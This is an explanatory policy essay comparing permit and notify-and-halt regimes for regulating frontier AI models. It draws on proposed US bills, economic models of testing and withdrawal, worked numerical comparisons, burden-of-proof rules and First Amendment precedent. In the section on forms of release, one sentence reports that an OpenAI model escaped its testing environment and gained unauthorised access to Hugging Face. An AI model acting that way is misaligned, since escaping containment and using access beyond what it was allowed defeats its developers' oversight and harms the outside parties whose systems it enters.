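# Permits Before Release or Notice With a Power to Halt: Two Ways to Regulate Frontier AI Models

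## Permits, notifications and stop orders explained

Frontier AI regulation consists of rules, many of them still proposals, for the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those that run ChatGPT and Claude. Much of it concerns what a developer must do before releasing a new model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers two ways to make developers follow safety standards. A government can empower an authority to find and punish breaches, or it can require a licence to deploy a model and perhaps to develop one.

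Under a *permit regime*, a developer may not release a product until a regulator has approved it. Under a *notify-and-halt regime*, the developer must notify the regulator, usually has to wait a set time, and may then release the product unless the regulator orders otherwise. A *stop order* forbids, suspends or restricts the release or use of a product. Both regimes let the government act before anyone is hurt, whereas under liability a court makes the developer pay afterwards.

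Permits can cover more than a model's release. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the making of a model into hardware, training and deployment, and notes that a government could require a licence at each stage. It could also require a single licence at deployment, with conditions on how the developer trained the model.

Under either regime, the regulator can make two kinds of mistake. It can let a dangerous model onto the market by approving it or failing to stop it (a wrongful release), or keep a safe one off the market by refusing it, delaying it or ordering a halt (a wrongful stop).

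### Notice, waiting period, power to halt

A full notify-and-halt regime has three parts, though legislators can leave some of them out. First, the developer notifies the regulator that it plans to release a model. Second, a waiting period, which runs from the notice to the first day the model can lawfully be released, gives the regulator time to examine it. Third, the power to halt lets the regulator act on what it finds.

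President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for notice and a waiting period, but both are voluntary. It asks AI companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before a full public release, according to *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, would require notice and give the government a power to halt, but it sets no waiting period. A developer would have to publish a report on a new model before or when deploying it, so officials may first read about the model on the day the public gets it. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and without that power the reporting duty would be only a disclosure rule.

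The AI Kill Switch Act, also a House bill, mainly concerns the power to halt. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down systems it deems capable of catastrophic harm. A regulator with only this power, and no right to notice, would have to find out for itself which models needed stopping.

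In a permit regime, the application serves as notice, the waiting period lasts until the regulator decides, and a refusal blocks release as a stop order would. A separate power to halt is still useful because an approved model may turn out to be dangerous after release. If the permit statute omitted that power, the regulator could not correct a mistaken approval.

A rule against releasing a model unless some condition is met is a permit regime only if the condition is a regulator's approval. The FRONTIER Act forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement creates a register rather than a permit, because the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the clause gives officials no power to refuse it because they think a model unsafe. S. 2938, a bill in the U.S. Senate, comes closer to a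 permit, since it forbids deployment by anyone who does not comply with the duties of a federal evaluation programme. However, that clause requires the developer's compliance, which is a lighter requirement than a favourable verdict on the model.

### Silence and the burden of proof

The two regimes differ in what they let the developer do if the regulator makes no decision in time. A permit regime bars release, while a notify-and-halt regime allows it once any waiting period is over.

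The default on silence is different from the burden of proof. The default applies when the agency has not made a decision. The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and persuade the decision-maker, and the party that fails to meet it loses. It matters when the agency does decide and the evidence is thin or points both ways. People often confuse the two, an easy mistake because the best-known permit regime, the one for medicines, also makes the applicant prove its case.

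Suppose tests don't settle whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen. The doubt counts against release if the developer has the burden of proof, and in favour of release if the regulator has it. This is true whatever rule the law sets for files the agency never opens.

Law outside AI has an example of each combination:

| | The applicant must prove its case | The regulator must prove its case |
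|---|---|---|
| **Silence blocks** | Drug marketing approval | Patent examination |
| **Silence permits** | Suspended utility rate filings | Securities registration |

The usual shorthand overlooks two combinations, which patents and utility rates illustrate. An inventor has no patent until the office grants one, but the examiner has to show why the claim should fail. (A patent is a right to exclude rivals, not permission to sell, so the parallel with product release ends there.) A utility has to justify a higher price, but the price takes effect if the commission has not ruled by the end of the suspension period. A legislature can therefore make AI developers prove safety without requiring permits. If it does require permits, it still has to decide who must prove what.

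### One model over ninety days

In this invented example, a developer has finished a model called Heron. On day 0, the developer files its test results and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the permit law, the regulator must aim to decide by day 60, but there is no consequence if it misses that target. The notify-and-halt law sets a 30-day waiting period and allows a stop order at any time, before or after release.

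Heron has an undiscovered fault: a patient user can prompt it to write working attack code for power grid controllers. The regulator's testers would find the fault in 20 days if they looked, and the developer would then need 25 days to fix it.

Under the permit law with an attentive regulator, the testers report the fault on day 20 and the developer returns a corrected model on day 45. The regulator tests it again and approves it on day 60, so by day 90 Heron has been on the market for a month.

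Under the notify-and-halt law, the testers also report on day 20, which leaves the regulator ten days to act before release becomes lawful. It issues a stop order on day 25. The corrected model arrives on day 45, the regulator lifts the order on day 60, and Heron has again had a month on the market by day 90.

The outcome is the same under both laws, but the regulator had more to do under the notify-and-halt law. It had to write a stop order before a deadline and be ready to defend it, whereas under the permit law it only had to withhold the permit. If the testers had needed 35 days, the notify-and-halt law would also have left Heron out with its fault for five days before anyone in government knew. But if Heron had been sound, the developer could have released it on day 30 under that law, up to a month before the permit came through.

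Suppose the regulator has no time to review Heron. Under the permit law, day 30 and the day-60 target both pass, and Heron is still in the queue on day 90, so its fault has hurt no member of the public. But a Heron without the fault would be waiting too, wrongly stopped without any official having decided to stop it.

Under the notify-and-halt law, the waiting period ends on day 30 and the developer releases Heron. If Heron is sound, the public has lost nothing by the regulator's absence. If it has the fault, this is a wrongful release, and by day 90 people have been using the model for 60 days. The regulator can still issue a stop order, but it probably won't unless a user, an outside researcher or the developer reports the fault.

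An overworked permit office can also approve applications without reading them. The public then gets the same faulty model, but with official approval. A permit regime protects the public if the regulator does nothing, but not if it approves every application it receives.

So the choice of regime matters most where the regulator is weakest. That is a realistic case to plan for with AI, because in 2024 Smith described machine learning expertise as concentrated in industry and academia and lacking in the federal government.

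### Forms of release and what an order can undo

The effect of a stop order on day 90 would depend on how the developer had released Heron. The order would also apply only if the law covered Heron. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models learn from broad data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks. The definition includes "could" because a regulator has to know which models to examine before anyone has found a danger in them.

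The same paper concedes that this is too imprecise for regulation, and legislators have turned to measurable thresholds. The FRONTIER Act covers foundation models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many; ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days. According to Asianet Newsable, the AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power by companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Such thresholds measure the scale of the effort, but a developer with better data or methods may reach the same capability with less, a weakness that Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge for computing power.

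*Hosted release* means running a model on servers that the developer controls and can switch off, and letting users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A stop order works well here because the developer can close access and so prevent any new requests to the model. However, users keep what they have already obtained. Attack code that Heron wrote on day 40 still runs on day 91, and a rival may have trained another model on Heron's answers.

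*Open-weight release* means publishing a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that others can run their own copies. Smith notes that once a developer has uploaded a model in full, anyone can download or modify it. A stop order can close the original download page and forbid the next version, but the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

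The regulator's main chance to stop an open-weight model comes before release, so the waiting period is the most important part of a notify-and-halt regime. A notice that arrives when the parameters are published is too late. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would need to learn of the danger another way, possibly from the independent evaluators that the largest developers would have to retain. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these evaluators would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary.

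A developer can also start with a hosted model and publish its parameters later. The FRONTIER Act lists this among the changes that can require a new report. This is sensible because a regulator that allowed a hosted model may have relied on being able to have it switched off.

*Internal use* is a developer's own use of a model, before or without any release. An order can stop it about as easily as it can stop a hosted service, since the developer controls the machines. But a rule tied to release doesn't apply to it. The FRONTIER Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company requires no release report. The bill would instead require large developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and would allow emergency orders to cover internal use.

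Unreleased models have already caused trouble outside the companies that developed them. Asianet Newsable reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. A stop order also might not contain a model that its developer keeps in-house. Smith warns that thieves could take a model from a poorly secured computing cluster, and a stop order could not recall the stolen copy, just as it could not recall a published one.

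### The choice in December 2026

AI bills of both kinds are before the US Congress, and none has passed. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would require approval of certain advanced models before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act rely on orders to halt, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft with a power to block. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers, alongside a Republican president. Politico reported that Representative Lori Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without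 her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 4 December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which ideas could enter final legislation.

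## Economic models of approval before release and withdrawal after it

Lawmakers choosing between these bills have to weigh the benefits lost when a model is released late against the harm done when a problem is detected late. Economists have studied the same choice for drugs, aircraft and mergers, and more recently for AI. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) compares three ways to govern a product that may prove harmful: a permit combined with a power to withdraw the product later, a power of withdrawal alone, and liability.

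### Testing first, then learning from use

In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Everyone shares the same estimate, q, of the probability that it is good. Testing costs money for as long as it lasts. Its results arrive as a noisy stream that drifts upwards for a good product and downwards for a bad one, and q rises and falls with them. After release, the testing costs end and information comes from use instead, which may be faster or slower than testing. While the product is in use, society receives a steady benefit if it is good and suffers a steady loss if it is bad.

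A planner who cared only about the public would set three thresholds for q. The planner tests the product until q either falls to the lowest threshold, and then drops it, or rises to the highest, and then releases it. After release, the planner withdraws the product if q falls to the middle threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thresholds are 30%, 50% and 80%. A product that starts at 60% stays in testing until the evidence moves q to 30% or 80%. If the planner releases it at 80% and bad reports then lower q to 50%, the planner withdraws it.

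The planner would not release a product at 51%. A product that close to the withdrawal point is worth almost nothing on the market, because the next piece of bad news would lead to its withdrawal, and more testing could show that it is good without exposing anyone to it. At 40% the planner would not leave the product on sale, but might still think it worth testing. Learning from use has no direct cost, but it harms the public whenever the product is bad, so some testing before release is worth its cost.

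The firm earns the same revenue from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would release the product immediately, without testing, and never withdraw it. The firm also can't charge for all the benefits of a good product. A vaccine, for example, protects people who never bought it. The size of this uncaptured benefit, or spillover, determines how the three rules compare.

### What each rule does to the firm's testing

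Under liability, the firm pays a charge for every day that a bad product is on the market. If there is no spillover, a charge equal to the full harm gives the firm the same interests as the public, and no regulator has to approve anything. With a spillover, the firm would collect only part of the benefit of a good product but, under that charge, bear all the harm of a bad one. It would abandon products too early, release the rest too late and withdraw them too soon, so the best charge is lower than the full harm.

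The regulator can commit to removing the product once q falls to a set value. Henry and colleagues compare this policy, withdrawal regulation, with a liability charge that would lead the firm to withdraw at the same point. Under withdrawal regulation, the firm keeps its revenue from a bad product until the regulator orders it off the market. Reaching the market is therefore worth more to the firm, so it tests for longer before giving up.

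The firm also tests when no rule requires it to. The regulator would immediately remove a product released right at the withdrawal point, so the firm first gathers enough favorable evidence to move the product away from that point. A stop-order power can therefore protect the public before the regulator uses it. This works only if firms expect the regulator to notice unfavorable evidence and act on it, which Henry and colleagues assume.

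The third rule, called authorization, lets the regulator set the standards for both release and withdrawal. The firm still decides how long to keep testing a weak product before dropping it. If the spillover is small, the firm persists too long, because it gains nearly as much as society from a good product and loses nothing from a bad one, so the regulator tightens both standards. If the spillover is large, the firm gives up too early, so the regulator relaxes both standards.

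Authorization does better than liability when the spillover is large enough, because liability would eliminate too many worthwhile products. A regulator with every tool available would use liability only when the spillover is modest. When it is large, the regulator would drop liability and set lenient standards for both approval and withdrawal. So if frontier AI models do much more good than their developers can charge for, this analysis supports requiring a permit that is fairly easy to get.

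Henry and colleagues think existing law fits this pattern. Ordinary consumer goods need little approval and face heavy liability, new drugs go through long trials and rarely face liability, and aircraft fall between the two. As a sign of lenience in aviation, they cite a 2015 audit that found one manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. This is weak support because nobody can observe the ideal standard to show that the real one is more lenient. Lenience may also have been a mistake in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the regulator certified 394 days after its first flight and which was grounded after two fatal crashes.

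### Assumptions behind the ranking

The AI bills pose a choice between a permit and a power to halt, but the formal ranking compares authorization with liability. The ranking's assumptions still nearly settle the choice in the bills, because the authorizing regulator can both refuse release and order withdrawal. If the regulator wants what is best for the public and using the power to refuse imposes no burden, it cannot do worse than with withdrawal alone, since it could always copy the release standard that firms would choose under that system.

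In practice, review takes time and money. The regulator in this analysis, however, sees test results as they arrive and approves the product the moment q reaches the standard. It has no queue and no staff to pay. The analysis therefore leaves out the delay that most troubles critics of permits, such as the weeks Heron spent waiting for a decision.

Other assumptions favour withdrawal after release. Henry and colleagues assume that harm accumulates day by day and stops when the product leaves the market, which fits a drug with a side effect better than an AI model that helps someone make a weapon. They also consider harm from a single event, and report that many of their results still hold. But once the event has happened, liability no longer gives the firm a reason to withdraw the product, so the regulator would have to order it.

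They also assume that test results are public, which is reasonable for drugs because the law makes firms disclose their trials. An AI developer without such a duty could withhold a bad result, leaving the regulator with a higher q than the developer has. Finally, they assume that the regulator maximises social welfare, though they concede that real regulators may lack expertise and that industry can capture them.

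A more familiar weakness of liability alone is that it can deter too little. Henry and colleagues credit Steven Shavell's 1984 work and a 1990 paper by Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson with showing that a mix of liability and prior regulation does better when injurers can escape suit or when court decisions are uncertain. A developer with assets worth 1,000 cannot pay for harm of 5,000. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters it least when the potential harm is greatest, which is a good reason to act before the harm occurs.

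### Waiting when harm cannot be undone

A government that holds back a product can still release it next year, but it can't undo the release of something irretrievable. If useful information is on the way, keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, which economists call the option value of waiting. This value exists even for a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about average outcomes.

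Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this to AI. Each sector of an economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may bring a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses, and some sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. A planner should move a sector to the new technology when

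αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [ Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ) ]

The left side is the extra output from switching today. Qₙ and Qₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster. μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket adds the old technology's lost output to the damage, δ, in excess of the new technology's output, and discounts both at the interest rate ρ minus each technology's growth rate g.

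If η is zero, the right side is also zero, and the planner switches as soon as the new technology is more productive, however likely the disaster is. So the case for waiting in this model depends entirely on irreversibility. For AI, this makes the case much stronger for open-weight release than for a hosted model.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the adopting sectors would then be unable to stop using the technology and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new technology improves faster. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay gives up little of the benefit when the benefit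 will keep growing quickly for so long.

These figures are not a timetable for AI policy. The 20% comes from doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters, and the authors stress how uncertain such values are. With the same numbers, waiting alone would add little to a permit review. In their model, the estimated probability of a coming disaster falls with every year that passes without one. Three months without a disaster would lower it from 20% to 19.8%, and 20 years would lower it only to about 8%. The value of a review that lasts a few months therefore has to come from what its tests find.

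This analysis assumes that people learn about the technology's dangers at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. It acknowledges that early use might reveal dangers, which would be a reason to try the technology in a few sectors first. In a 2024 paper, Joshua Gans made learning depend on use and found that this can justify faster adoption when society can reverse it.

Mergers raise a similar problem, since some of their effects appear only after the companies have combined, when separating them is expensive. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyzes when a regulator should promise not to reopen a case. The question also applies to halting an approved AI model, because a developer that fears a reversal may invest less in a model that deserved its permit.

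### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

Disagreement about the danger creates another problem. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that AI developers expect less harm than the rest of society does, and that the regulator can't observe any individual developer's beliefs.

Liability then fails even if courts work perfectly and developers can pay, because a developer that thinks harm is very unlikely expects to pay little, however high the law sets damages, and releases too readily. The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance for the harm that society expects. But to get the developer to make the right choice, it would have to adjust the tax to the developer's own belief, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

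A limit on the number of users avoids this problem, because the regulator can set it without knowing what the developer thinks. The best policy in this analysis has two stages:

1. If the expected benefit of full release exceeds the expected harm to everyone, the regulator allows it at once. Otherwise it permits only a beta test, which is a release to a limited number of users. More users make it likelier that the test reveals something, but they also add to the harm while it runs.
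2. The regulator looks at the results and either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI system.

This resembles a permit regime for risky systems only. But a notify-and-halt regime could achieve the same thing if the regulator could answer a notice by restricting release to a test group. The result assumes a regulator that always decides in time, so it doesn't depend on what happens by default if the regulator doesn't respond. It supports control before full release, which either regime can provide if the regulator is alert.

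The conclusion also depends on whose beliefs are used to judge welfare. Guerreiro and colleagues use society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, and assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society. If the regulator exaggerated the danger, its refusals would still count as optimal under this analysis, so someone who suspects regulators of excessive caution has no reason to accept the conclusion.

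The policy advice from Guerreiro and colleagues changed between the 2023 and 2026 versions of their paper, so neither version's advice should be treated as settled. In 2023, they found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient, but that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap. In the 2026 version, which centres on disagreement, testing followed by approval achieved the best outcome without liability.

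Their treatment of irreversible release is less persuasive. They represent it by giving the second period no weight, so information from a beta test has no later use and the regulator either allows the system or forbids it. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend waiting in a similar situation because, in their analysis, information arrives whether or not anyone adopts the technology. The disagreement is about where the information comes from. Laboratories can test an open-weight model before anyone downloads it, which gives the regulator a reason to wait for the results. If the danger shows up only in real use, waiting reveals nothing, and a small hosted trial is the better way to find out.

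Developers sometimes hold such trials without being ordered to. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026. They also describe a 2025 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, which favours adjusting user limits as evidence comes in when regulators don't know how quickly developers learn. Restricted releases and adjustable user limits both suit hosted models much better than models whose weights are published.

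### A worked comparison

None of these analyses includes the benefit lost while a safe AI model waits for a decision. To include it in a simple invented example, suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous and that each safe model yields 10 units of benefit a month once it is released. A permit review takes three months and misses 20% of the dangerous models, while a notice window takes one month and misses 50%. Let H be the harm from a dangerous model that gets through, in the same units and net of any good the model does.

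Each regime's expected loss is the cost of delaying safe models plus the harm from dangerous ones that slip past:

- Permit: 0.95 × 10 × 3 + 0.05 × 0.20 × H = 28.5 + 0.01H
- Notice: 0.95 × 10 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.50 × H = 9.5 + 0.025H

Compared with the notice window, the permit adds 19 units of loss from delay but reduces expected harm by 0.015H, so it is better once H exceeds about 1,267. A safe model would take more than ten years to produce that much benefit. With no review, the expected loss would be 0.05H, and the notice window is better than that once H exceeds 380. So in this example a government should require no review for small potential harms, notice for medium ones and permits for the largest.

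Suppose that a later stop order averts 60% of the harm under either regime. The order helps more under the notice regime, where a larger number of dangerous models are released, so the threshold rises to about 3,167. Averting 60% may be realistic for a hosted model, but an order against an open-weight model may avert almost nothing, which would leave the threshold near 1,267. If H is 2,000, a permit is better for the open-weight model and notice is better for the hosted one.

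Wrongful refusals also count against the permit. Suppose that a safe model has a useful life of a year, and that the permit office refuses 10% of safe models while the regulator under the notice regime stops 2%. Refusing a safe model forfeits the nine months of use left after review, worth 90 units, and stopping one forfeits eleven months, worth 110. These errors add 8.55 units to the expected loss under the permit and 2.09 under notice, so the threshold rises to about 1,697 without a later halt.

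The table gives the harm above which the permit wins, changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | No later halt | Later halt averts 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,267 | 3,167 |
| Wrongful refusals as above | 1,697 | 4,243 |
| Permit review misses 40% of dangers, not 20% | 3,800 | 9,500 |
| 1% of models are dangerous, not 5% | 6,600 | 16,500 |
| Permit review takes 12 months, not 3 | 6,967 | 17,417 |

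A slow permit office weakens the case for permits about as much as a fivefold fall in the danger. Careless review can eliminate that case, because an office that missed 50% of dangers would protect no better than the notice window and take three times as long. The case for permits therefore depends on a thorough and reasonably quick agency as well as a large possible harm.

### What a month of delay costs

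The 10 units a month stand for the value of having a new model sooner, which depends on how soon a better one arrives. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines benchmark results into a Capabilities Index. It found in 2026 that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any later model has. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

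If one developer had to wait three months, or about 13 weeks, while its rivals did not, a better model would typically come out before its own reached the market. The developer could lose the whole period in which it had the best model to sell. Even a one-month window would use up more than half of the seven weeks.

The public would lose less, because it could use the rival's model. Suppose that a safe model yields 10 units a month for the seven weeks (about 1.6 months) in which it would have led, and only 2 a month afterwards. The public then loses 18.8 units from a three-month delay instead of 30, but still loses 10 from a one-month delay. The threshold without a later halt falls from 1,267 to about 557. Rapid progress therefore increases the developer's loss from a permit but, in this case, makes the permit easier to justify for everyone else.

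That changes if every developer has to wait, because no rival's model fills the gap. Each new leading model is released three months late, so the public is always about two leading models behind. The flat 10 units a month is then the better estimate, provided it measures the improvement over the best model already available rather than the new model's total value. A national law covering all large developers would come closer to this case, although models released abroad might still fill part of the gap.

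Seven weeks is only a rough guide to either cost. The index measures capability, and a model can take the lead by a margin few users would notice. The review also delays release more than development, since the developer can keep using the model internally in the meantime, with whatever risks that brings.

### How regulators and developers respond

The example treats the miss rates and the share of dangerous models as fixed, but people can change both. Developers know something about their models before they file, so a strict permit office might lead them to hold back dangerous ones. If they held back half, the threshold above which the permit is the better choice would fall from 1,267 to 950. But if the effort of applying kept 10% of safe models off the market, the threshold would rise to about 1,837. Each of those safe models would be as great a loss as one the office refused, but the office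 would have no record of it as a refusal.

Economists can work out what follows from a given rate, but they need evidence to know what the rate is, and there is very little for frontier AI. An AI model that has caused no catastrophe so far may be safe or may have avoided one by chance, and past harms are a poor guide to the size of one that has never happened. Acemoglu and Lensman leave measuring the costs and benefits to future research.

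Regulators also have their own reasons to delay. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi 2020) studies an official who approves innovations with limited information and is later judged by people who know how they turned out. Such an official limits or delays approval even when no new information is coming. If AI regulators behave this way, a three-month review could grow much longer without making anyone safer. Under a notify-and-halt regime, the same official would have to issue a stop order, which would be easier or harder depending on how much the law required her to prove.

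## Who has to prove what

How easily an official can halt a model, or a developer can get a permit, depends on which of them has to prove their case and how convincingly. Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The *burden of production* is the duty to present enough evidence to make the question worth deciding. The party with the *burden of persuasion* loses if the evidence doesn't settle that question.

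One side usually has both the duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade, but a legislature can split them. A decision in the Environmental Law Reporter (1977) quotes an earlier mine safety ruling that described such a split. The government first had to produce evidence, and the mine operator then had the burden of persuasion. A similar AI law might require the regulator to produce one test in which a model wrote working attack code. The developer would then have to prove the model safe.

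### A model with a 30% chance of being dangerous

The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. Most civil cases use a preponderance of the evidence, which means a claim must be more likely true than not. American courts require clear and convincing evidence in some more serious matters, such as ending a parent's rights over a child, and proof beyond reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction. Emergency powers often require less than a preponderance, such as reasonable grounds to believe that a danger exists.

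Suppose everyone who has seen the evidence on a model puts the chance that it is dangerous at 30%. The table gives the outcome under each standard. Only the preponderance standard has an agreed percentage, so the other figures are rough.

| Standard of proof | Regulator must prove danger | Developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds (say 20%) | Held back | Released |
| Preponderance (over 50%) | Released | Released |
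| Clear and convincing (say 75%) | Released | Held back |
| Beyond reasonable doubt (say 95%) | Released | Held back |

Suppose a model is 70% likely to be safe. Under the ordinary civil standard, it would be released whether the regulator had to prove danger or the developer had to prove safety, because it is more likely safe than not. Only under the two strictest standards would the outcome depend on who had the burden of proof. The model would then be released if the regulator had to prove danger and withheld if the developer had to prove safety. If a legislature moved the burden to developers but kept the civil standard, it would change the result only when the evidence was evenly balanced.

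The burden and standard of proof together determine the chance of danger at which a model stays off the market. A regulator who must prove danger to 25% and a developer who must prove safety to 75% face the same threshold. If a wrongful release does r times as much harm as a wrongful stop, the threshold that minimises expected harm is 1/(1 + r). With r at 9, the regulator should hold back any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. The 30% model should stay off the market if a wrongful release does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a wrongful stop. The ratio is surely higher for a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe, so requiring the developer to meet only the civil standard would be too lenient.

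Legislators can also make the burden of proof easier or harder to meet by changing what the party has to prove. A regulator who can't show that a model is probably dangerous may still be able to show that it probably carries a serious risk. The FRONTIER Act's test for suspending a model is an imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring only a risk makes the test easier to meet, but requiring that the risk be imminent makes it harder.

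Evidence rarely comes as a percentage that both sides accept. An estimate of 30% might rest on two tests or two hundred, and a tribunal could reasonably refuse to rely on it if there were only two. When there is almost no evidence on file, the tribunal doesn't need to weigh it. The party with the burden of production loses, whether that is a regulator seeking an order or a developer seeking a permit.

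### Where American law starts

The *Administrative Procedure Act* (5 U.S.C. § 556(d), reproduced by the National Archives) places the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless a statute provides otherwise. An agency seeking a stop order would therefore have the burden by default. So would a developer seeking a permit, since the Act treats licensing as a kind of order. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Burden of proof* similarly places the burden on the applicant or the proponent of an order unless the presiding officer decides otherwise.

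If Congress doesn't say who has the burden of proof, a permit law makes the developer prove that a model is safe, and a notify-and-halt law makes the regulator prove that it is dangerous. Congress can assign the burden differently under either kind of law, but it has to do so expressly.

An agency can't easily shift the burden of proof to developers on its own. The Labor Department used to let miners with lung disease win their benefit claims when the evidence was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court rejected that practice in 1994 in *Director v. Greenwich Collieries*, holding that "burden of proof" in the Administrative Procedure Act means the burden of persuasion, as USLegal's *Burdens of Proof in Adjudicative Hearings* explains. An AI agency would therefore risk a lawsuit if it wrote a regulation making developers disprove danger in a stop-order hearing, although some agencies still shift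 the burden by regulation.

The section also requires "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence", which the Supreme Court interpreted in 1981 to mean a preponderance of the evidence. But the section applies only to formal hearings, and most agency decisions don't involve one. Where Congress doesn't require one, the agency can act on its own file, and a court later reviews whether the decision was reasonable. A regulator could issue a stop order that way with much less proof.

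### Licences to speak

The Constitution overrides these rules if releasing a model counts as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a permit regime for films. A Baltimore exhibitor had shown *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the film would have received a licence, but prosecuted him anyway. The Court reversed his conviction and held that a state can require advance submission only with three safeguards:

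1. The censor must prove that the film is expression the Constitution doesn't protect.
2. Within a brief, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court. Any restraint before the court rules can only preserve the status quo, for as short a time as possible.
3. The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's film board had no deadline for decisions, a film it rejected could not be shown during an appeal, and the exhibitor had to persuade the courts to overturn the rejection. In the only reported case that recorded timing, the first court ruling took four months and the final ruling took six. The state's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case, though exhibitors presumably appealed only when they expected to win.

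All but one of the states still censoring films stopped within two years of the ruling, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*. Maryland rewrote its statute and continued until 1981. The new burden of proof may not be the only reason the other states stopped, because attitudes to obscenity were also changing.

An opponent of AI permits can build on this case by pointing out that developers publish a model's parameters and code, and that the model's answers are text. A law that forbids publication without a licence is a *prior restraint*, a restriction that applies before anyone has spoken, and courts presume that such restraints are invalid. A permit modelled on drug approval, with no deadline and the burden of proof on the developer, would fail Freedman's tests. A notify-and-halt law that required the regulator to prove its case would come closer to passing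 them. In 1999, a federal appeals panel relied on Freedman in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* to strike down export licensing for encryption source code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent.

Defenders of permits can reply that the law would regulate what a model does, regardless of what it expresses. In 2001 another appeals court held that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but that Congress could restrict its function. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago didn't need Freedman's safeguards for park permits, because the city issued them without regard to what anyone planned to say. Model parameters are less like speech than source code is, since nobody can read them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The reply is weaker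 if the regulator refuses a model for what it would tell people, such as how to make a pathogen, because that looks like a judgment about content.

Stop orders are open to much the same legal challenge as permits. Freedman allows a final restraint only after a judge has ruled, so a law that let an official keep a model off the market indefinitely on her own authority would be vulnerable. Justice Douglas, who agreed with the result in Freedman, would have ruled out even temporary court injunctions.

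Congress could instead write Freedman's safeguards into a permit law, because the Court accepted advance submission in principle. The Court suggested that exhibitors could submit films early enough for the courts to finish their review before opening night, and a developer could likewise submit a model while still using it internally. But under those safeguards the regulator would have to prove danger, meet a deadline and go to court, so the permit system would differ little from a notify-and-halt system. The Court's example of an acceptable procedure was a New York law on obscene books that required no advance submission. It provided for a hearing one day after the two sides set out their positions, and the judge had to rule within two days of the hearing's end.

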